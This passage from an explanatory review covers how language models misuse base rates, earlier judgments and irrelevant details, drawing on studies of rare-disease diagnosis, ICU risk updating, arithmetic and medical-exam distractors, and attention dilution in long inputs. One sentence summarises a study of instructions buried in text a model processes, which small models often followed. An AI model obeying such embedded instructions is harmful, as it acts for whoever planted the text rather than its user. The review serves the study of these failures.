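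In another experiment, the models marked each organ or structure with a box instead of stating a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes on 84% of typical images and 10% of rare ones. Mayer and colleagues see this as a sign that the error arises before the model puts its answer into words. But the same language model writes the coordinates of the boxes, so an expectation of two kidneys could lead it to draw two boxes.

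Mayer and colleagues conclude that weak visual information and strong expectations probably both contribute, and that their experiments cannot determine the source of the error. That is a fair reading of the evidence, and how much each factor contributes may vary by image. A fifth leg on a dog is large and distinct, but an extra ureter (a thin tube that drains a kidney) is easy to miss on a scan.

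Weak perception is a much poorer explanation for errors on text puzzles, because the changed word is in the prompt and models often repeat it in their answers. Recall is the best-supported explanation for these errors, though deliberate correction of the user is a plausible cause of some.

### Humanity's First Exam

The vision-language models in these studies date from 2025. Newer models do far better on easy questions, but images remain a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test of 544 prompts that most people should find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

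The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because this rule selects questions that models are known to get wrong, the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. A stricter score requires a model to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family. The same five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the leader as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five reached 100% when a single success within a family was enough, so they had the necessary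 abilities but did not use them reliably.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text, since it cannot recover details the model never extracted from the image. This smaller benefit is consistent with the results on rare anatomy.

Humanity's First Exam measures reliability on easy questions, but it does not isolate errors in which a common pattern overrides a detail. The closest match is a group of 13 question families that require a model to follow an instruction against its natural output, as the Memo Trap task did. The overall score combines these with questions about counting, colour and arithmetic, which may have no common answer that could override the details. For example, a model that miscounts steaming mugs may have misperceived the image, since there is no well-known number of mugs to recall.

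## Base rates and rare conditions

A model that checks invoices can get its starting estimate of how likely fraud is from three places. The prompt may state that one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. If it doesn't, the model relies on what it learned from training text about how common invoice fraud is. If the model has already assessed the same invoice, its earlier judgment may also be in the input.

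Each of these can serve as the prior in Bayes' rule, but they deserve different amounts of trust. A stated base rate should normally count in full. A base rate absorbed from training text is a good guide only if fraud is about as common among the clerk's invoices as that text suggests. An earlier judgment should count only if it contains information that is no longer in the model's context.

A model that gives the base rate too much weight will override a decisive detail. The opposite error, base-rate neglect, is to react to a detail while ignoring how rare the condition is.

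### Base rates stated in the prompt

Breast cancer screening is the usual example of base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have cancer. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7%. Someone who neglects the base rate may answer 80%.

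Many people neglect base rates, and older language models did too. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 made this mistake about as often as people do. It also notes that both people and models do better when the problem gives counts, such as 8 women with cancer and 99 without it among those who test positive.

Current models rarely fail when the problem sets out the numbers plainly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested 20 new scenarios, each with three base rates and two levels of test accuracy. The correct answers vary widely:

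| Base rate | Correct answer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms | Correct answer with 80% hits and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

Jhang measured how much the log-odds of a model's answer rose with the log-odds of the base rate. The slope should be 1, and it is 0 if the model ignores the base rate completely. When asked for a single estimate, all the models had slopes close to 1 and small errors, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model run with its thinking mode off.

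Results were much worse when Jhang put the numbers into short stories. Five models each gave single estimates for eight stories on five response scales:

| Model | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, with reasoning | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120B reasoned before answering. Some scales were unusual, such as 0 to 13, but Qwen3-8B did even worse on the ordinary 0 to 100 scale, with an average error of 37 points.

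These errors are not necessarily base-rate neglect. Across all the answer formats Jhang tried, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers on the ordinary scale matched a percentage in the story. Jhang's count doesn't separate answers that repeated the test's hit rate, which would be classic neglect, from those that repeated the base rate, which would be the opposite error.

The errors more likely come from failing to do the calculation than from a fixed tendency to ignore base rates. In a later experiment, Jhang asked four models without thinking modes, including Qwen3-8B, to break the arithmetic into steps. Their average error fell from 5.1 points to 0.8. Models could have shown their working on the plainly worded problems too, since the prompt specified only the last line of the answer.

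Most real cases don't come with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so the model has to combine the base rate with its own impression of the case. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small open models whether a person or an AI wrote each of a set of German texts, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the share from 20% to 80% moves the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so a model's odds of answering "AI" should become 16 times as high, regardless of its impression of the text.

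Laubrock tested each model before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before it, the higher share multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 4.1, depending on the model. After it, five of the six models overreacted, by factors ranging from 39 to about 56,000. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, at 3.4. (Laubrock reports the changes in log-odds.)

The wording also had a large effect. When the sentence gave the human share before the AI share, the factor for the trained Gemma 3 4B dropped from about 42,000 to about 270, although the information was the same. The trained models also gave more extreme log-odds to the differences between texts, which explains part of the overreaction. But in most models, the base rate gained weight even relative to those differences.

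Language models therefore don't weigh stated base rates consistently. A model that can apply Bayes' rule when given all three numbers may still misuse the base rate when it has to supply the rest of the evidence itself. The models in Laubrock's experiment had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the error may be larger or smaller in leading systems.

### Base rates absorbed from training

A base rate that the model absorbed in training is harder to study because the prompt doesn't state it. One solution is to ask the model for its own estimates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model first estimates how likely each is to be the doctor. The prompt then adds that one of them recently performed surgery, and the model estimates again. Finally, the model estimates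 what percentages of doctors and nurses of that person's gender perform surgery.

These answers can be checked against each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model puts the chance that the woman is the doctor at 40%, and estimates that 30% of female doctors and 2% of female nurses perform surgery. Given that she performed surgery, it should multiply its initial odds of 2 to 3 by 15 (30% divided by 2%), which gives 10 to 1, or 91%. An answer of 75% would be lower than its own figures imply. Either the new evidence had too little influence on the answer, or the model didn't use the figures it stated.

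Larger models may be more consistent with Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of model size and agreement with the rule among models that had only been pretrained.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a more practical task, diagnosing rare diseases. It uses 2,000 records of real patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Each record lists the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the models had to name the five most likely diseases in order. The paper groups the cases by prevalence according to the rare-disease database Orphanet. "Ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer than 10 people per million, and "less rare" diseases affect 10 or more.

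They compared the language models with two programs that match a patient's findings against stored disease profiles. One was a simple retriever that they built themselves, and the other was Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct:

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
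| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% |

The decline is even steeper within the rarest classes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right in 45.8% of cases where the disease affects 10 to 90 people per million, 18.2% where it affects 1 to 9, and 0.4% where it affects fewer than one. The retriever's accuracy in the same classes was 34.0%, 26.7% and 25.2%.

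Two features of the data exaggerate the contrast. One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for about a third of the less rare cases. The small models' accuracy falls by a factor of about 2 to 6 between the two groups when every disease counts equally, compared with 9 to 25 when every case does. The retriever also had an unfair advantage, because many disease profiles drew on the same publications as the patient records. The figures in the table already allow for some of this overlap. Under the strictest correction, the retriever's accuracy was 6.1% on less rare diseases and 5.2% on ultra-rare ones. This was still nearly the same for both groups, but no longer clearly better than the best small models.

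### Lack of knowledge as a rival explanation

The collapse on ultra-rare diseases could mean that models give common diseases too much weight, but it could also mean that they never learned what the rare diseases look like.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the models failed to use the evidence, since the retriever's results show that the patient's findings contain enough information to identify many of these diseases. Those results don't rule out that the models lacked knowledge of the diseases, because the retriever can compare the findings with profiles of 8,553 diseases, which a language model has to recall from training.

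A lack of knowledge better fits the gains from larger models. On ultra-rare diseases, accuracy rose from 4.6% for the best small model to 18.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning, while on less rare diseases it rose only from 40.6% to 48.2%. Larger models tend to retain more obscure facts, which would help most with the rarest diseases. Reasoning added only 1.9 points on the ultra-rare cases that DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered both with and without it, so the model mostly could not work out the missed diagnoses by reasoning more.

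Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a disease's rarity from that of exposure in training. They used the number of patient records for a disease as a rough measure of how much people have written about it, and compared diseases with similar numbers. The gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. However, the comparison had only 13 matched pairs, and they acknowledge that it weakens the exposure explanation but doesn't rule it out. They also cite an analysis of published case reports in which accuracy depended on how often the medical literature mentioned a disease and did not fall as diseases became rarer.

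A model could also fail this test by using base rates correctly. Suppose disease A is 100 times as common as disease B, but the patient's findings are 20 times as probable under B. A is then five times as likely as B. In a test with equal numbers of patients with each disease, B is 20 times as likely as A. Nearly half of the 2,000 sampled patients had ultra-rare diseases, a far larger share than any ordinary clinic would see, and the models received only the findings. The retriever's ranking ignores prevalence, so its flat results don't show that it would do better in a clinic.

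The accuracy figures cannot separate these explanations. One test for missing knowledge comes from the Scientist QA experiment, where errors almost disappeared once the prompt contained both candidates' profiles. If supplying disease profiles had the same effect here, recall would be the main problem. Telling the models how common ultra-rare diseases are in the sample would show whether they were applying the wrong base rate.

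Whatever the cause, a confidence filter cannot solve the problem for the small models. The best of them was right in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so even if a perfect filter kept only the most reliable 10% of its answers, at most 46% of those would be correct.

### Rare targets in visual search

People also absorb base rates while they work. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified form of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

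Some of the increase is reasonable, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a tool when tools are rare. But the volunteers also gave up sooner, so they missed tools that a longer look would have revealed. Giving up early is dangerous in baggage or cancer screening, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

None of the experiments in this section shows the same effect in a language model. Jhang gave the models each problem in a separate conversation, so they could not learn from a run of cases that targets were rare. Laubrock's experiment comes closest, but he told the models how common AI texts were instead of letting them find out. A lower stated share made the models less likely to answer "AI", but changed how well they told the texts apart only slightly and inconsistently. A direct test would place the same target in long runs of cases, vary how many of the other cases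 contain a target, and compare how often the models miss it.

### A model's own earlier judgment

An assistant that follows a case over time will often have its previous conclusions in its input. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers checked the written reasoning of 17 models and found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most frequent cognitive bias was anchoring, or holding on to an early diagnosis. But an earlier judgment can influence an answer without appearing in the written reasoning, so measuring its effect requires an experiment.

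Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested a language model on records from 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. The model estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, up to four times, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission. To isolate the effect of the model's previous estimate, they kept the current evidence fixed and replaced that estimate with an invented one of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

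Raising the supplied risk from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. In a separate group of patients, where the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points. Both results come from Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off, so they may not apply to larger models or reasoning models.

Some movement would be correct if the earlier estimate carried independent information, for example because it came from a doctor who had examined the patient. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% multiplies the prior odds by 81. If the current evidence favoured neither outcome, the new estimate should rise by the full 80 points. If the evidence favoured ventilation by about 25 to 1, the new estimate should rise by 26 points, from 74% to almost 100%. A 26-point rise could therefore even be too small.

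But the model received the figure as its own earlier assessment, which would have rested on data it still had. Each prompt summarised the previous 24 hours of measurements, and all the assessments took place within 24 hours of admission, so the summary covered the period behind the earlier assessment. Using that assessment as well counts the same measurements twice. The figure should probably have barely changed the model's estimate, except to reflect any details the summary had lost.

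Zeng and Zhang also report that a misleading prior increased the average error by 26.2 points compared with a helpful one. This is the same result in another form, because the error changes by exactly as much as the estimate. If replacing a prior of 90% with one of 10% lowers the estimate, the error rises by that amount for a patient who needed a ventilator and falls by that amount for a patient who did not.

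Tests using the model's real earlier judgments provide better evidence of harm. Zeng and Zhang compared estimates made with and without those judgments, and checked both against what happened to the patient. The earlier judgment made the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, and the average error rose by 3.6 points. Error also rose in the seven other models they tested, though in some by less than a point.

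Anchoring may not explain all of this. Seeing the earlier judgment raised the estimates by 9.5 points on average. Since at most half of the assessments preceded ventilation within 24 hours, a general rise like this would tend to increase the average error. Qwen3-8B was also poor at the task even without its earlier judgments. It ranked a case that led to ventilation above one that didn't in only 54.5% of comparisons, while guessing would achieve 50%.

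### Worsening and improving patients

In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the earlier judgment fixed and changed the new measurements. They made each patient's breathing worse or better by matched amounts:

| Strength of change | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation (points) | Extra oxygen (litres per minute) | Rise in estimate when worse (points) | Fall in estimate when better (points) |
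|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | 45.2 | 25.6 |

The model nearly always adjusted its estimate in the right direction, and it adjusted more when the change was stronger. The estimate barely moved when the prompt only repeated the old measurements. But the model responded more to bad news than to good news, so its estimate could stay high after a patient had begun to recover.

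Correct reasoning can change a risk estimate by more percentage points after bad news than after good news. If a patient has a 20% risk and receives new evidence with a strength of 5 to 1, Bayes' rule raises the risk to 56% if the news is bad, a change of 36 points, and lowers it to 5% if the news is good, a change of 15 points. Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by dividing each change by the largest possible change in that direction. After this adjustment, the bias towards bad news disappeared for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones.

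This adjustment doesn't quite match Bayes' rule either. In the example, the bad news moves the estimate 44% of the way from 20% to 100%, and the good news moves it 76% of the way from 20% to 0%. By this measure, a perfect reasoner would appear to favour good news in low-risk patients. The model favoured bad news instead, most strongly in the group with the lowest earlier estimates, so the limits of the probability scale are a poor explanation for its bias.

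The matched changes may not have been equally informative, though. A fall in oxygen saturation from 97% to 90% is a clear warning, but a patient at 97% can improve by only three points. Zeng and Zhang kept all changes within physiological limits, which would have made some of the improvements smaller than the matching deteriorations. Showing that the model was wrong to react more strongly to deterioration would require the likelihood ratios of the changes, which the study did not estimate.

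### Selecting reliable revisions

Zeng and Zhang first tried to reduce the influence of earlier judgments with instructions. They told the model in one prompt to assess the current evidence before looking at its earlier estimate, and warned it in another that the estimate might be wrong or out of date. Each prompt reduced the influence of the earlier judgment by less than 1.5 points, and neither made the estimates more accurate. The warning increased the average error by 0.4 points.

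They then developed a rule called Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update. The model makes one estimate with its earlier judgment and one without it. A simple program checks seven measurements of breathing and blood chemistry, and gives each a score of +1 if it has clearly worsened since the last assessment, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise. If C is the sum of the scores and k is a chosen minimum, the rule keeps the estimate made with the earlier judgment only when

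|C| ≥ k, and C has the same sign as (estimate with earlier judgment − estimate without it)

In all other cases, the rule uses the estimate made without the earlier judgment. Suppose the estimate is 55% with the earlier judgment and 40% without it. If two measurements have worsened and the rest are unchanged, C is +2, so the rule with k = 2 uses 55%. If only one has worsened, it uses 40%.

Without the rule, 60.4% of the changes that affected accuracy were harmful. With k = 2, the share fell to 46.9%, while random selections of the same number of revisions still averaged 60.4%. Selecting revisions by their agreement with the measurements therefore worked better than selecting them at random.

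However, the rule used the earlier judgment in only 5.6% of assessments with k = 2 and 1.7% with k = 3. Average error with k = 2 was almost identical to the error without any earlier judgment, so leaving that judgment out of the prompt would have worked about as well.

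## Irrelevant details and long inputs

In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, a model's earlier judgment changed its new estimate, although that judgment added almost no information. Some details should have no effect. Suppose the clerk asks about an ordinary invoice and mentions that his sister once lost money to a fraudster. That detail is a distractor, meaning added information that has no bearing on the correct answer. A model that holds the payment because of it makes the opposite error to one that overlooks a new account number.

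Both errors are failures to select what is relevant, and a single fault can produce both. The new account number should add 6.2 to the log-odds of fraud. The sister's story has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should add nothing. Suppose a model treats both details as related to fraud without distinguishing which one is evidence, and adds 3.1 for either. It then estimates a 2% probability of fraud from either detail alone, when the correct figures are 33% for the new account number and 0.1% for the sister's story. Making this model more sensitive to details in general would improve the first estimate and worsen the second.

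### Arithmetic problems with an extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. They varied the sentence to produce 58,052 problems, which they called GSM-IC. An OpenAI model of the time, writing out its steps, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of the altered ones. The original score is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of their methods could solve.

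Only 6% of the 100 problems were solved in every sampled version, each with a different distractor. The figure is low partly because each problem appeared in about 40 versions and a single error counted as a failure. Even a model with an independent 99% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only about two-thirds of the time.

The content of the irrelevant sentence affected accuracy more than the size of the number in it. Accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was unrelated to the problem's topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem. The size of the number made a difference of only about four percentage points.

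The best-known item of this kind comes from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The researchers call such remarks "no-operation" statements, because they call for no step in the calculation. Adding them lowered accuracy for every strong model:

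| Model | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did require subtraction. If so, the kiwi error belongs to both families. The model acts on an irrelevant detail because a common pattern (a number after "but" changes the total) overrides the fact that small kiwis still count as kiwis.

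Some items are less clear-cut. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food and answered $39. The word "if" suggests that the donation affects the answer, and a careful person might hesitate too.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also claimed that changing the names and numbers in a problem lowers accuracy, and concluded that language models don't reason formally. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) retested the claim about accuracy and found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models. In several of those, larger numbers in the new problems explained some or all of the decline. The drops in the table are too large for larger numbers to explain much of them, but they show that models are sensitive to irrelevant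 remarks, which is a narrower finding than an inability to reason.

### The number and the kind of distractors

Later tests vary the number of distractors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from networks of quantities, which let them add between 1 and 15 irrelevant quantities without changing the steps needed to reach the answer. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions in which every step was correct fell from 43% to 19% as distractors increased. GPT-4.1's share fell from 26% to 2%. One wrong equation fails the whole solution under this measure, and final-answer accuracy fell less. GPT-4.1 also failed about three-quarters of the problems with only one distractor, so many of its failures were due to something other than the number of distractors.

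Newer models handle irrelevant statements in logic puzzles well. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding 20 such statements lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy only from 99.7% to 98.8%, though Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on four-step deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most models were stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and two small ones, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, made no errors with 128. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64 rules. Neither size nor training for reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

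A single sentence that suggests a particular wrong answer can cause more errors than dozens of irrelevant rules, which are fairly easy to discard because they never connect to the conclusion. The clearest evidence for this comes from medicine.

### Medical questions with irrelevant clinical words

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The sentence used a term from a wrong option, either in a joke or metaphor or in a remark about someone other than the patient. One question asks which kind of virus caused a boy's urinary infection, and the added sentence mentions that the patient joked about a novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose the virus it suggested, even though it noted that this virus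 isn't typically associated with urinary infections.

Losses ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points. Proprietary models lost a little under 4 points on average, while general-purpose open models lost nearly 11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both reasoning models, were among the most robust. Models with more baseline medical knowledge tended to lose less, but further training on medical text made no consistent difference.

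GPT-4o's error is partly understandable, because exam writers seldom include a detail for no reason. But the assumption that every detail matters fails in the setting that concerns Vishwanath and colleagues, where software drafts notes from a recorded consultation that also contains family gossip. Even useful material can distract a model. When they supplied excerpts from a standard medical textbook, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 10.3.

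Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made the distractors harder to resist. For every question, the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote several candidate sentences for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that moved that model furthest towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the questions, and neither found one where the added sentence changed the correct answer. The table compares these targeted distractors with the earlier set by Vishwanath and colleagues:

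| Model | No distractor | Earlier distractors | Targeted distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical, reasoning) | 74.6% | 65.5% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |

The last column is a stress test, not an estimate of how often a stray remark would mislead a model in a clinic. The models are also small by current standards.

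The errors are systematic, though. Models chose the option that the distractor pointed to 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without it. Four models that scored about 65% on the clean questions scored 41% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one, so they were treating the sentence as evidence in both cases. A test whose irrelevant remarks happened to favour correct answers would have hidden this fault by raising the models' scores.

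A model can also recognise a distractor and still follow it. In one case, the added sentence said that an aunt's parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers, and one of the wrong answers was "teardrop cells". Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot a red herring, then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells".

Irrelevant details can also help a model answer correctly. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of a model asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. Its top answers included "love" and "football". When the prompt also included a sentence about the language of Russia, they shifted to Spanish, because the added sentence made clear that the answer should be a language.

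### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B, which lost 30 points to the targeted distractors with reasoning off and 20 with it on. But written steps give irrelevant details, as well as relevant ones, a second chance to affect the answer.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. They found none in older tests such as GSM-IC, where the reasoning models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, so they wrote questions that are trivial except for their distractors. In a typical question, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, reads up to five sentences of irrelevant probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits it has, which is always 2.

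Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% with the longest reasoning, and to about 80% when the distractors were code snippets. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, and with the code snippets its accuracy rose when the researchers requested more reasoning. The written steps show models identifying the simple answer, then returning to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

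The study compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In one, the researchers asked for more or less reasoning, so any change in accuracy is an effect of the request. In the other, they collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. As with the altered pictures, a question's difficulty can cause both long answers and errors. Opus 4's accuracy declined under both methods. R1's steep decline on the fruit questions appeared only when the researchers sorted by length, so it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

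In a task closer to ordinary use, models had to predict students' grades from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning. Showing the models a few students with their real grades largely removed the problem.

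Gema and colleagues also worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began solving it, much as they did with the altered riddles. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, accuracy tended to rise as they added irrelevant sentences, most clearly for o3. They think the added sentences made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model answered the actual question. Distractors can therefore prevent shortcut answers, and a test that combines distractors with familiar puzzles may not reveal a model's weakness to either.

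Later studies point the same way, but the effect depends on the prompt and the model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that, without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading but related material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four. That comparison also sorted answers by length, so the same doubt applies. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests distractors that are themselves instructions, buried in text the model is supposed to process. Reasoning often made small models more likely to follow these instructions, while large models used reasoning to filter them out. For images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models mention irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, particularly in wrong answers.

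### Dilution in one attention head

A long input adds a different problem, because the decisive detail must share attention with all the text around it. Each of a model's many attention heads computes its own weights. A head gives each earlier token a score, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. The weights therefore add up to 1, so more weight on other tokens leaves less for the detail.

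Suppose one relevant token scores D higher than each of N others, which all have the same score. Its weight is

weight = e^D ÷ (e^D + N)

If the relevant token's attention score is higher than every other token's by D = 5, its weight is e^5, or about 148, times that of each other token. Among 100 other tokens, it gets 148 ÷ 248, or 0.60 of the attention. Among 10,000, it gets 148 ÷ 10,148, or 0.015. The token is still as relevant and has the highest score, but the other tokens together now get 0.985 of the attention.

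To keep half the attention, the token needs a lead of D = ln N over N other tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule. The required lead is 4.6 for 100 other tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. It grows slowly, but a head that learned to separate tokens in short texts may not produce a large enough lead in long ones.

Real tokens don't all score the same, and a few close rivals matter more than a mass of filler. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, extend the formula to cover this. If a share p of the other tokens comes from passages that resemble the right one, then approximately

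weight = 1 ÷ (1 + N × [(1 − p) × e^(−D₁) + p × e^(−D₂)])

where D₁ is the relevant token's lead over filler and D₂ its lead over the similar passages. In the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that specialise in finding information, they measured leads of about 7 to 10 over filler and 2 to 3 over similar passages.

With N = 10,000 and leads of 8 over filler and 2.5 over similar text, the weight is 0.23 when everything else is filler. It falls to 0.012 when a tenth of the text is similar and to 0.001 when all of it is, so the first tenth accounts for about 95% of the drop.

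Accuracy follows a less steep version of this curve. Gao and colleagues gave models 128,000 tokens of text in which one passage contained the answer, then gradually replaced the filler with passages on the same topic that didn't contain it. In one of these tests, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy occurred as the first tenth of the filler was replaced.

Another of their experiments fits the formula less well. They shortened inputs from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, in one series by removing similar passages and in another by removing random ones. Removing similar passages cut that material to about a fifth, so it should have raised the weight on the answer roughly fivefold. Removing random passages left all the similar ones in place, so it should have changed little, provided that random passages score about as low as filler. But accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both series.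 Longer inputs therefore seem to reduce accuracy in a way that competition inside one attention head doesn't explain.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

- A detail usually covers several tokens, and a model has many heads in many layers. One head with a sharp preference may find what the rest miss.
- Weight is not influence. A head multiplies each weight by the content it draws from that token, so thousands of irrelevant tokens may contribute little, and later layers can amplify a small signal.
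- Position affects the scores. According to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), two distant positions can look alike to a head, which then can't distinguish a distractor from the evidence.
- Some designs change the rule. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a version that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) discusses one that multiplies every score by a constant s times ln N. The weight then becomes N^(sD) ÷ (N^(sD) + N), which doesn't shrink with length as long as sD is at least 1.

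Changing the attention formula after a model has been trained can lower its accuracy. Gao and colleagues sharpened the attention of Llama 3.1 8B, which should have favoured the highest-scoring passage, but accuracy fell at every mixture they tried because the model had learned to work with the original weights.

Dilution also can't explain most of the errors in short prompts. The car-wash question is only a few dozen tokens long, and a token whose attention score is 5 higher than those of 30 other tokens would get 83% of a head's attention.

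### Finding a detail and using it

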